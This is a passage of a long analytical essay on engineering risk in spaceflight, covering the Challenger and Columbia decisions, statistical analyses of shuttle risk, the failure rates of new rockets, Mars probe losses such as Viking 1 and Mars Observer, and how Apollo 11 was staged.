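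At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA the evidence was inconclusive and that Thiokol recommended a launch. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, had argued with Mulloy during the break and continued after the call. He believed Thiokol had qualified the motor only down to 40°F. Mulloy said this limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald called that reading asinine, because so much fuel would hardly cool even after hours in extreme cold.

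Reinartz and Mulloy did not report Thiokol's objections to the officials above them who had the final say on launching. Four senior officials, including the launch director and the head of the shuttle programme, later told the Rogers Commission that they had not known of the objections.

Lund testified that in the past he had always had to prove to Marshall that the boosters were ready to fly. That night he was trying to prove that they would fail, and he couldn't. This reversal decided the outcome, because both sides could agree that the evidence was inconclusive. If Thiokol had needed to show that the joint was safe at 26°F, inconclusive evidence would have stopped the launch.

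### The flights without damage

The argument about soot at 75°F depended on comparing only the flights with damage. Gas or heat had affected the rings in field joints on seven flights, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. These temperatures are spread over almost the whole range in which the shuttle had flown, so among these flights temperature appears to make little difference.

A list of damaged flights cannot show how often damage occurs at each temperature, because it leaves out the flights without damage. Crews had recovered and inspected the boosters from 23 flights. The field joints were undamaged on 16 of them, all launched at 66°F (19°C) or above.

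| Joint temperature | Flights inspected | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 250. That somewhat overstates the evidence, because the dividing line between cold and warm flights was chosen by looking at the data. A more serious objection is that all four cold flights took place after crews had begun testing the field joints at the higher pressure, which could explain the damage. But the pattern remains among the 15 flights after that change, where all four cold ones had damage, compared with two of the 11 warm ones.

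Neither NASA nor Thiokol had made this comparison before the launch. The University of Waterloo has used the case to teach statistics students the risk of judging a trend from only part of the data.

### Predicting the damage at 31°F

In 1988 a committee of the National Academies included a risk analysis of the O-rings in its review of NASA's methods. The next year the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller one, using only data from before the accident. The 23 flights had 138 primary rings in their field joints, nine of them damaged. The statisticians fitted a logistic regression, which relates the odds of damage to temperature. If p is the chance that a ring is damaged and t is the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, their equation is

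ln(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156t

Each degree of cooling multiplies the odds by e^0.1156, or about 1.12. At 31°F (−1°C), the launch temperature they used, the right-hand side is 5.085 − 3.584 = 1.501. The odds are e^1.501, or about 4.5 to 1, so p is about 82%.

| Joint temperature | Chance of damage per ring | Expected number damaged out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 75°F | 3% | 0.2 |
| 60°F | 14% | 0.8 |
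| 53°F | 26% | 1.6 |
| 31°F | 82% | 4.9 |

The last row is an extrapolation to 22 degrees below the coldest previous flight and is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the expected number of damaged rings runs from about one to nearly six. Even the low end is more than twice the average of 0.4 rings per flight on previous flights.

A joint fails catastrophically only if gas erodes the primary ring and gets past it, then erodes the backup and gets past that too. Dalal and colleagues multiplied the chances of these steps, as in the event trees for reactors. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F was at least 13%, or about 2.3% for each of the six joints if the joints are independent. Waiting until the joints reached 60°F (16°C) would have cut the overall chance to about 2%. The later steps in this calculation rest on very few incidents, so the 13% is much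 less certain than the effect of temperature on damage.

The statisticians also knew which part had failed, while the people on the call had many other parts to worry about. But NASA had enough reason to wait even without a regression. Thiokol's engineers had given a physical reason to expect danger from the cold, no shuttle had launched in such cold, and a delay would have done little harm compared with losing a shuttle and its crew.

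### One in 100 or one in 100,000

At a televised hearing, Feynman dropped a piece of O-ring rubber into iced water to show that it lost its spring when cold. In an appendix to the Commission's report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

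He rejected that figure mainly because managers had worked backward from how safe the shuttle ought to be. They had argued that a vehicle with people aboard must be extremely reliable, and had then given its parts failure rates low enough to produce the required total. Some parts had a stated failure rate of 1 in 100 million, which nobody could have measured.

The record of other rockets pointed to a much higher risk. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights by solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman noted that many of these were early flights of new designs and thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets. With careful selection and inspection of parts, NASA might get the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not down to 1 in 1,000. Every shuttle flight needed two such rockets to work, which doubled the risk.

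The shuttle's 24 flights without a loss were weak evidence of safety, though some managers took comfort from them. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a failure rate as high as 3/24, or one flight in eight. Laplace's formula gives a best estimate of 1 in 26.

The clean record also could not show whether the engineers or the managers were right. The chance of 24 successes in a row is 79% at the engineers' estimate of 1 loss in 100 flights, and nearly 100% at the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. The loss of the 25th flight was much stronger evidence. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is about 22% on the engineers' estimate and 1 in 4,000 on the managers', which makes a loss almost 900 times as likely if the engineers were right. Their figure was an informal judgement, but it was roughly right, since the shuttle eventually lost two vehicles in 135 flights.

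### Did managers break the rules?

A common explanation of the accident is that managers knew the joint was dangerous and broke the rules to keep to their schedule. NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, summarises the Commission's similar but milder view that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to prevent a predictable accident. The Commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation to please a major customer.

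The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with much the same explanation but gave it up after years in the archives. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that the managers had mostly followed the rules. She called what went wrong the "normalization of deviance", a phrase some writers now use to predict a similar accident with AI. Engineers found damage that the design did not allow for, analysed it and judged it tolerable. The next flight came back safely, and everyone came to expect the damage. When worse damage appeared, the engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design, so nobody ever had to decide to take a large risk.

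Much of the evidence fits her account. Thiokol's engineers, as well as its managers, had repeatedly judged the joint safe enough to fly. Boisjoly himself testified that he had been comfortable with flying under normal conditions because the backup ring should work in the first moments after ignition. A NASA official who signed the 1983 waiver said the boosters were among the parts that people in the programme worried about least. NASA had no launch rule about the temperature of the joints. Mulloy followed the permitted procedure when he waived the bar on launching. Hardy said he would not overrule the contractor. He also asked for the recommendation in writing, which managers would be unlikely to do if they knew they were gambling with the crew's lives.

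But some people at NASA and Thiokol did break rules. NASA required Marshall to report bars on launching to the next level of management, and Marshall did not. In December 1985 a Thiokol engineer asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. When the Commission asked why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Two NASA managers said NASA had approved the 1983 waiver so that the next flight, less than a week away, could take off, but the official who signed it denied this.

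Vaughan's account explains the years from 1981 to 1985 better, because dozens of people reviewed the damage and few of them wanted to stop flying. It explains the night before the launch less fully, because engineers said plainly then that the launch would go beyond anything they had accepted before. Vaughan also attributed that decision to habit, particularly a rule that engineers should support their claims with numbers. Boisjoly had no numbers, so his colleagues treated a sound physical argument as a feeling. That is plausible, but it does not explain why NASA demanded stronger proof for delaying than for launching. Pressure from the schedule and a major customer explains that more easily.

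If the first explanation is right and managers broke rules, NASA could punish them and enforce the rules more strictly. If the second is right and people following the rules gradually accepted more damage, stricter enforcement would not have helped. NASA would have needed a limit that it could not relax just because earlier flights had returned safely. The original design allowed no erosion, and a rule to stop flying when that limit was broken would have grounded the shuttle after its second flight.

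## Columbia and the space shuttle's whole record

NASA did have a strict limit for another part of the shuttle. Its specifications prohibited the fuel tank from shedding debris that could endanger the vehicle, and required the heat shield to withstand only a blow about as hard as a paper clip dropped from a table. Debris hit the shuttle much harder than that on every flight, and NASA kept flying. On 1 February 2003, 17 years after the loss of *Challenger*, *Columbia* broke up 16 minutes before it was due to land, and all seven people aboard died. It was the shuttle program's 113th flight.

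### How foam broke the wing

The tank held liquid hydrogen and oxygen, and a layer of foam kept ice from forming on the outside. The thickest foam was in two ramps, shaped by hand, over the fittings near the shuttle's nose. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a piece of the left ramp came off 81.7 seconds after launch and hit the left wing.

The piece of foam weighed less than a kilogram. Because it was so light, the air slowed it almost at once, which made the collision faster. It lost a third of its speed in about a sixth of a second, and the wing ran into it at more than 800 km/h. The foam hit the eighth panel of the wing's leading edge. The panels were made of reinforced carbon-carbon, which withstands more heat than the shuttle's tiles but is brittle. The impact made a hole, which did no harm in orbit. During re-entry, very hot air flowed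 in through the hole and melted the aluminium structure until the wing failed.

A few days after the accident, Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme manager, held up a piece of foam at a press conference and discounted foam as the cause. "We were comfortable with it," he said, which Vaughan compares with what managers might have said about the O-rings. That July the board had engineers in Texas use a gas gun to fire a block of foam of the estimated weight at the estimated speed into a panel that had flown on *Atlantis*. It made a hole about 40 cm across. The test proved only that foam could break a panel, but the wreckage and the sensor data from the flight pointed to a hole in the same place.

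### Twenty-two years of foam

On the shuttle's first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many tiles that NASA had to replace more than 300. Engineers said they would have had trouble approving the launch if they had known this would happen. On later flights, shuttles came back with an average of 143 marks on their tiles.

The first known loss of foam from the left ramp was in 1983. NASA classed it as an "in-flight anomaly", which meant someone had to fix the problem or show it was harmless before the next launch. Managers closed the case once workers had repaired the tiles, and the paperwork did not mention fixing the foam. Foam came off the ramp again in 1992 and caused the largest area of tile damage yet. Afterwards, one NASA office called the problem an "accepted flight risk" and another said it was not a safety issue.

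The closest call came in December 1988, when debris from a booster's nose cap hit *Atlantis* and knocked off a tile. The missing tile happened to be over a thick aluminium antenna plate. The commander, Robert Gibson, told the board that without the plate, the heat might have burned through. In 1992 something made two gouges in a leading-edge panel, which NASA attributed to "most likely orbital debris" without establishing where the debris came from.

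In October 2002, three months before *Columbia*'s last launch, a piece of ramp foam tore the insulation on a booster. For the first time, managers did not class a known ramp loss as an anomaly. They told the tank's engineers to find the cause, but let two more shuttles fly before the answer was due, the second of which was *Columbia*.

At the review before the first of those flights, NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off the ramps. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the calculation sleight of hand. The office had counted only the 61 flights since the previous known loss, which left out three earlier losses. It had treated the right ramp, which had never been seen to shed foam, as just as likely to do so as the left, and had assumed that no foam came off on flights without usable pictures. The board found seven losses in the 72 flights with good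 pictures of the left ramp, or about 10%. Five of the seven were on *Columbia*, and the board's explanation was that *Columbia* had carried a suitable camera more often.

The tank's engineers also argued that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. But flights on which the ramp stayed intact gave no evidence of what would happen when it broke. NASA knew of only four ramp losses at the time, all harmless. At 95% confidence, that record is compatible with a chance of up to 53% that the next loss would be disastrous.

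### Sixteen days in orbit

Engineers spotted the strike on film the day after launch, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. Over the weekend, analysts at Boeing estimated the size and speed of the foam quite accurately. They then estimated the damage with Crater, a formula for how deeply debris digs into a tile. Its developers had tested it on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches (about 50 cubic centimetres), and the foam that hit Columbia was about 400 times that size.

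The Crater formula predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted this because the formula had overestimated damage in small tests and did not account for the tile's dense bottom layer. For the leading edge they used a similar formula, based on tests with ice, which predicted that debris would go through a panel if it struck at more than 15 degrees. In one of the paths they had modelled, the foam hit the panels at 21 degrees, but they judged that a panel would survive because foam is less dense than ice. Both adjustments had reasons, but they made the damage look milder, and neither formula had been tested on debris as large as the foam. The engineers' briefings to managers did not discuss damage to the panels.

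The engineers knew they needed pictures of the wing, and three separate requests went out. In one of them Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield, asked whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help. On 22 January the Defense Department began preparing to photograph the shuttle. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked several senior people, but not the team analysing the strike, whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. None did, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it.

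Ham had said at a meeting the day before that there was little anyone could do about damage during the flight. She also reread the case for flying after October's foam loss and wrote to Dittemore that it "was lousy then and still is". The board thought she was by then more concerned with the next launch, which NASA might have to delay if that case proved unsound. She asked whether foam was too light ever to endanger the shuttle, and a colleague's reply began "NO".

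Managers therefore knew that foam could be dangerous, but expected engineers to prove that this piece was. The night before *Challenger*'s launch, Thiokol's engineers had faced the same demand. *Columbia*'s engineers needed pictures to prove the danger, but had to show that they needed the pictures before they could get them. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good military pictures would be.

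### Whether NASA could have rescued the crew

The board asked NASA to work out what it could have done if it had found the hole early. *Atlantis* was already being prepared for a launch on 1 March. Ground crews working around the clock could have had it ready by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests. *Columbia*'s crew could have lasted until 15 February, when they would have run out of the canisters that removed carbon dioxide from the air. The two shuttles would have met in orbit, and the seven astronauts would have crossed over in spacesuits.

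The board called a rescue by *Atlantis* "challenging but feasible". The plan had a margin of five days, but everything had to go right, and NASA would have had to confirm the damage within about the first week. *Atlantis* also had the same kind of foam ramp, so its crew of four would have faced the hazard that had trapped *Columbia*'s crew. The alternative was a repair in orbit, filling the hole with scraps of metal and a bag of water that would freeze in place, which NASA rated "high risk". A rescue might well have failed, but Ham was wrong to assume that there was nothing to try.

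### Which reforms lasted

The hardware changes after *Challenger* lasted best. Engineers redesigned the booster joint, and no joint failed in the remaining 110 flights. According to the Los Angeles Times (2003), President Reagan also stopped the shuttle from carrying commercial satellites, which removed one source of pressure to launch often.

The Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster* reports that NASA officials objected to comparisons with *Challenger* because even junior staff could now raise concerns that would halt a launch. That was an improvement, but it applied to reviews before a flight, and *Columbia* was already in orbit.

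Reforms that depended on money and attention faded. In 1988, two years after *Challenger*, Mission Control asked the crew of *Atlantis* to inspect the damage to their shuttle the day after launch, but in 2003 managers declined to have *Columbia*'s crew look for damage. NASA still had safety staff, but budget cuts had weakened them, and they attended the meetings about the foam that hit *Columbia* without challenging anyone. When a colleague asked NASA's top safety official about getting pictures of the shuttle, the official deferred to the shuttle's managers.

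Schedule pressure had also returned. To keep the support of the White House and Congress, NASA had promised to complete the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, which required ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date.

The historian Alex Roland told the Los Angeles Times that NASA had responded to the Rogers Commission in just the right way, but that its resolve had eroded. One reason, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, was that NASA had come to rely on past success instead of sound engineering. Success also makes cutting safety staff look like an easy way to save money, because after many years without an accident it is hard to point to anything they have prevented.

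The board concluded that the failures behind *Challenger* had never been fixed, and that NASA had come to accept foam just as it had accepted damaged O-rings. Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that makes this comparison, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), so it is not an independent test of her theory, although the history of the foam does support it. One important difference is that in 1986 Thiokol's managers heard their engineers advise against launching and overruled them after NASA challenged the advice, whereas in 2003 the engineers' worries hardly reached the managers who could have acted on them.

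The board made 29 recommendations, 15 of them to be met before the next flight, as Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. An independent group judged that NASA had met 12 of the 15, according to BTW Media. Some of the group's members complained in a statement published by SpaceRef that NASA's leaders had concentrated on meeting the recommendations and missed chances to change how the organisation behaved. When *Discovery* flew in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off a different ramp, which managers had ruled out as a threat months earlier. The foam missed the shuttle, and NASA stopped flying for another year to redesign the tank.

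### Two losses in 135 flights

The shuttle program flew 135 missions, the last in 2011, and lost two shuttles. That is a rate of about 1 loss in 68 flights, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 in 560 to 1 in 19.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of loss per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers, before *Challenger* | 1 in 100,000 |
| J. H. Wiggins Company, 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| R. K. Weatherwax, 1983 | 1 in 35 |
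| NASA, partial risk assessment, 1995 | 1 in 131 |
| Unpublished analysis, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| NASA, full risk assessments, 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| Flight record, 1981–2011 | 1 in 68 |

Most of these figures come from *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett. If the managers' estimate of the risk had been right, the chance of losing two or more shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. At the working engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight, it would have been 39%. NASA told the public in 1981 that the shuttle was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. Three years before *Challenger*, Weatherwax, an outside consultant who drew more on data than on judgement, estimated the risk to within a factor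 of two of the shuttle's eventual record.

The shuttle's risk changed a lot over 30 years, which an average doesn't show. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) recalculates the risk at earlier stages using what NASA had learned by the end of the programme, and puts it at 1 in 12 for the first flight. A newspaper report quoted in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) gives odds of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16.

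Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk fell in steps, rather than steadily with experience as engineers often expect. It hardly fell at all over the first 25 flights, then dropped by about 40% after *Challenger*, when NASA fixed the joints. In the late 1990s the risk rose by about 80%, because NASA had stopped using an ozone-destroying gas to make most of the tank's foam and the new foam shed more debris. That change did not cause the loss of *Columbia*, because workers still made the ramps with the old gas. After that accident the risk fell by about 35%, and by the last flights it was around 1 in 90.

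These figures depend on hindsight, and analysts who know which parts failed may overstate how likely those failures were. If the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss was only about 8%, so either NASA was lucky or the estimate is somewhat high. But at that risk, the chance of at most one loss in the first 25 flights was 27%, so the record does not rule out the estimate.

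### Why success hid the danger

Successful flights did little to reduce the risk because a safe landing did not reveal what needed fixing. A flight counts as a success whether it sheds no foam or sheds foam that narrowly misses a weak spot. Suppose foam came off the ramp on one flight in ten, and one piece in ten hit something vulnerable. Foam would then destroy one shuttle in every 100 flights on average, and NASA would have about a one in three chance of flying 112 times without such an accident. Those flights would also include about 11 cases of foam loss that NASA could study if it looked for them.

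A better risk assessment would have helped, but it would still have understated the risk. When Benjamin and colleagues removed the lessons of the two accidents from the retrospective model, the estimated risk for the first flight fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42. They estimate that by the 25th flight the true risk was about five times what a careful assessment would have found. The missing risk came from hazards that engineers knew about but had underrated, including the O-rings and the foam. Benjamin and colleagues recommend leaving a wide margin between the calculated risk of a new system and the highest risk its owners will accept.

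Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, attribute much of the optimism to leaving out human error. They reviewed more than 50 failures, mostly of rockets and spacecraft, and found that human mistakes, such as inadequate testing, mattered far more than faulty parts. A calculation based on the failure rates of parts will miss most of those mistakes.

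### Starliner and Artemis

NASA has since faced two similar decisions. In June 2024 Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew to the space station in Starliner, a new capsule built by Boeing, and several of its thrusters failed as it approached. Boeing thought the capsule could bring them home safely, but NASA was not convinced and sent it back without them that September. It landed safely, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025, according to ARY News' *Boeing Starliner test flight labeled top-level mishap by NASA*.

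This time managers treated doubt as a reason not to risk the crew. They also had another capsule available, which made caution much easier. The safe landing does not show they were too cautious, since a single safe landing is possible at almost any level of risk.

The decision to launch looks worse. Starliner had already had trouble on its uncrewed flights, as NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, acknowledged in a statement reprinted in NASA Watch's *Boeing Starliner* (2026). In February 2026 NASA put the crewed flight in its most serious class of mishap, alongside the *Challenger* and *Columbia* disasters (Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026)). Investigators blamed leadership and culture as well as hardware and inadequate testing. Isaacman said that "the most troubling failure revealed by this investigation is not hardware", according to Smithsonian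 Magazine. NASA and Boeing were still looking for the technical root cause when the findings came out.

The other decision concerned the heat shield of Orion, the capsule in NASA's Artemis Moon programme. On an uncrewed flight in 2022, the shield unexpectedly lost chunks of its charred surface. After investigating, NASA kept the design for the next flight but changed the re-entry path. The day before the landing, Krishna (2026) pointed out in *Artemis II's last test* that the shield had no backup and that at least one prominent critic still doubted it.

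Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon and landed safely on 10 April 2026. NASA found that the heat shield had lost far less material than on Artemis I, in smaller pieces, and had behaved as ground tests had predicted. According to *It turns out that Orion’s much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026), independent safety officials were praising changes made by NASA's leaders by September. One flight cannot establish a low failure rate, and NASA had again flown people with a part that had not worked as designed. But its engineers had tested their explanation on the ground before relying on it, whereas with *Columbia* nobody fired a large piece of foam at a wing panel until after the crew had died.

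## Space probes, new rockets and the first Moon landing

New rockets and space probes are better evidence about first attempts than the space shuttle, which flew 24 times before its first disaster. A new rocket's maiden flight is a first attempt, and nobody can reach a probe to repair it once it has left Earth.

### Maiden flights

The failure rate depends on what counts as a success. Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* uses the company's launch database to list orbital rockets that first flew between 2010 and March 2025. It counts Europe's Ariane 6 as a failure, although the upper stage malfunctioned only after reaching orbit. It counts the American company Blue Origin's New Glenn as a success, although the company lost the booster it was trying to land. The chief executive of the German company Isar Aerospace called the first flight of its Spectrum rocket, in March 2025, "a great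 success", although the engines shut down after about 30 seconds and the rocket fell into the sea.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, is stricter. Under its *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005), a flight fails if the rocket does not complete every normal phase. But an explosion before the rocket moves does not count as a flight, so it does not enter the rocket's flight record.

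Slingshot counts 18 failures in 40 maiden flights, or 45%, with a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 62%. The rate fell to 27% on second flights (7 of 26) and 6% on third flights (1 of 18). Two of 13 fourth flights failed, and none of 12 fifth flights did. Makers learned from their failures, but some also gave up, which removed bad rockets from the later figures. Five of the 18 rockets that failed on their maiden flights had not flown again. Across all orbital launches in 2024, 8 of 259 failed, according to Slingshot's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses*.

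Other counts range from 10% to 73%, depending on which rockets they include. In 2006 The Space Review counted the first orbital attempt of each family of rockets since Sputnik. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* counted only brand-new designs. The FAA guide compared makers that had never launched successfully with experienced ones. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) counted the first two flights of American rockets whose makers had at least five successes. It treated a rocket with a changed engine or boosters as a new one.

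| Launches counted | Failures | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt of each rocket family, to 2006 | 21 of 48 | 44% | The Space Review |
| Maiden flights of brand-new rockets since 2000 | 3 of 10 | 30% | Seradata |
| Maiden flights, 2010–2019 | 4 of 16 | 25% | Slingshot |
| Maiden flights, 2020–March 2025 | 14 of 23 | 61% | Slingshot |
| New rockets from makers with no earlier success, 1980–2002 | 8 of 11 | 73% | FAA |
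| New rockets from experienced makers, 1980–2002 | 5 of 18 | 28% | FAA |
| First two flights, experienced American makers, 1980–2017 | 15 of 151 | 10% | Cross and Vesely |

(Slingshot names only 39 of its 40 rockets, so the two decades add up to 39.)

Seradata found that half of new rockets had failed on their maiden flights since 1990, but only three of ten since 2000, and suggested that new rockets were getting more reliable. Ten flights were too few to show this, since three failures in ten are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. The rate has been much higher since 2020, probably because more newcomers are launching. Eight of the 14 failures in that period were by companies that had never reached orbit, such as Astra and Relativity Space.

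The FAA's figures also suggest that experience matters a great deal. If it made no difference, chance would produce a gap this wide in favour of experienced makers only about 2% of the time. But Ariane 6, Japan's H3 and India's SSLV all failed on their maiden flights despite coming from experienced makers. Cross and Vesely's rate is so low partly because it includes old rockets with extra boosters, whose first flights are not really first attempts.

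The failure rate since 2010 is almost the same as the rate for all rocket families up to 2006. This weakens an objection, made by a contributor to The Space Review, that launches from the 1950s are a poor guide to modern rockets because essentially nobody knew how to build one then. Engineers have since learned how, but each new company still has to acquire that knowledge. Many companies can also afford to lose a small rocket with no crew, and may learn more cheaply from a failed launch than from another year of ground tests. Their record therefore understates what engineers could achieve if they had to succeed the first time.

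Cross and Vesely warn that a probabilistic risk assessment usually describes a mature rocket, one whose early flights have already exposed design errors and careless installation. The real risk on a first flight can be ten times as high. For an imaginary two-stage rocket from an experienced maker, they estimated a 13% chance of failure on the first flight, falling to 1.3% after ten flights without a failure. The FAA assumes slower progress. After two launches, both successful, its reference value for the chance of failure on the third is still 28%.

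### Missions to Mars

The table counts a Mars mission as a success if its main spacecraft reached Mars and did most of its planned work, even if it lost a small lander it carried. Several Soviet missions that sent back some useful data count as failures. The figures are a rough count from launch records and leave out probes still on their way.

| Launched | Missions | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 12 | 3 |
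| 1970s | 11 | 3 |
| 1980s | 2 | 0 |
| 1990s | 7 | 2 |
| 2000s | 6 | 6 |
| 2010s | 6 | 5 |
| 2020s | 3 | 3 |

In total, 22 of 47 missions succeeded (47%), but the success rate rose sharply, from 8 of 32 missions before 2000 to 14 of 15 since.

NASA lost two probes in 1999, just before the improvement. *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team* attributes the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter to a navigation error that sent it into the atmosphere. One team's software gave thruster force in imperial units, and another team read the numbers as metric. NASA's *Significant Incidents In Uncrewed Missions* attributes the loss of Mars Polar Lander to software, which probably registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as touchdown and shut off the engines too high.

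The Soviet Union, the United States and Japan all failed on their first attempts to reach Mars. Europe, India and the United Arab Emirates each succeeded with their first orbiter, between 2003 and 2021. These three could draw on decades of other countries' failures, so their first attempts were less novel than the earliest attempts.

### Viking 1

Viking 1 counts as a success. It landed on 20 July 1976 for a 90-day mission and was still sending pictures and weather data six years later. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California could fix some problems by changing its software over a radio link. In November 1982 they sent a change that cut off that link.

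According to Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, three of the lander's four batteries were losing capacity by January 1982. Experts advised discharging them to a set voltage instead of for a set time, and on 19 November a station in Australia transmitted the new instructions. The lander did not respond. Engineers first suspected that a low-voltage switch had tripped. Within a week they discovered that they had written the new battery settings over the part of the computer's memory used to point the antenna at Earth.

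This mistake was so serious because one of the lander's two receivers had already failed, and the other was permanently connected to the steerable antenna. Once that antenna pointed the wrong way, the lander could not receive commands or send a reply that reached Earth.

The engineers had prepared for the loss of the second receiver. In January 1982 they had programmed the lander to start transmitting by itself if it received nothing from Earth for eight sessions in a row, or about two months. But this program also worked only if the antenna pointed at Earth.

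The team used a simulator to work out where the wrong settings had aimed the antenna, and sent commands at times when the lander might receive them. Three early sets of commands were useless because someone had left out a required sequence of 256 bits. In February 1983 the team sent 312 commands in one session. It gave up in March, although engineers still planned to listen in May for an automatic transmission, according to JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983). Nobody received another signal from the lander.

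Yudkowsky fairly describes Viking 1 as a case in which an error destroyed the means of correcting errors, but the failure did not happen on a first attempt. The lander had been on Mars for more than 2,200 Martian days, and its operators had sent it commands many times. They were also short of people and equipment. Fewer than 30 people worked on the project by 1980, and staff had to load commands by hand after NASA retired the old control computers. A simulator that could reconstruct the antenna's position might have revealed the mistake before they sent the command.

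### Mars Observer

Mars Observer, which NASA launched in September 1992, failed before it could begin its main work. On 21 August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars, it switched off its transmitter and prepared to fire small explosive charges that would open valves and let helium pressurise its propellant tanks. Controllers had planned 14 minutes of silence because the shock might damage the transmitter's tubes, but they never received another signal.

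The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) had no data from those minutes, so it worked by elimination through 59 possible failures and judged one the most likely. The spacecraft carried a fuel and an oxidizer that ignite on contact, in separate tanks fed by the same helium supply. During the 11-month cruise, oxidizer could have seeped backwards past two check valves (meant to allow flow in only one direction) and condensed in the cold pipes beyond. The helium would then have pushed it into a pipe wet with fuel. A few tenths of a gram burning there could have weakened the titanium pipe enough for it to burst. Escaping helium would have made the spacecraft spin at perhaps 30 to 50 degrees a second, too fast to keep its antenna pointed at Earth or its solar panels at the Sun.

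Most of the evidence for this came from tests done after the loss. JPL measured the leakage through identical valves and calculated that one or two grams of oxidizer could have got through during the cruise, even if both valves were working. An Air Force laboratory then mixed the two liquids in similar pipework. The pressure did not jump in most tests, but in one test with four grams of oxidizer it rose enough to make steel tubing bulge. These tests did not reproduce weightlessness. The board could not rule out a faulty pressure regulator, a short circuit, or part of an explosive valve shooting into a fuel tank. JPL's own inquiry also considered leaking oxidizer a possible cause, according to its paper *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified*.

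Mars Observer's propulsion system was based on those of satellites in Earth orbit, whose pipes stay warm. NASA had planned to pressurise the probe's tanks five days after launch, before much oxidizer could leak. But other spacecraft had run into trouble after early pressurisation, so in February 1992 managers decided to wait until the probe was near Mars, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The delay probably created a new problem by giving the oxidizer more time to leak.

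Engineers could not have reproduced 11 months of weightlessness on the ground, but before launch they could have run JPL's leak tests, which took no more than a few hundred hours. The investigation board blamed too much reliance on the past record of hardware that the project had adapted to a very different mission. NASA made a similar mistake when it cited the Titan rocket's joints as evidence that the shuttle's were safe.

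Switching off the transmitter deprived NASA of the best evidence of what went wrong, and the board recommended keeping spacecraft in contact during critical events. NASA continued exploring Mars after the loss. Mars Global Surveyor, launched in 1996, carried copies of most of the lost instruments and succeeded.

### Apollo 11

The Moon landing of July 1969 is the strongest counterexample to the idea that people fail on the first attempt. It succeeded despite very pessimistic forecasts. According to Jones (2018), in *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle*, a team led by Joseph Shea, a senior Apollo manager, calculated that 30 astronauts would die before three returned safely, even if every part worked at least as well as anything built before. Jones reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that NASA's managers found such results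 so alarming that they stopped the analysis to avoid frightening the public.

NASA then spent several years reducing how much of the first landing would be new. Astronauts practised docking and spacewalks near Earth in the Gemini programme of 1965 and 1966, and robot probes showed that the Moon's surface would support a lander. The Apollo flights then added new steps.

| Mission | Date | Main new step |
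|---|---|---|
| Apollo 4 | November 1967 | First Saturn V Moon rocket, and re-entry at about the speed of a return from the Moon, with no crew |
| Apollo 5 | January 1968 | Lunar lander in Earth orbit, with no crew |
| Apollo 6 | April 1968 | Second Saturn V, with no crew |
| Apollo 7 | October 1968 | Crew in the main spacecraft, in Earth orbit |
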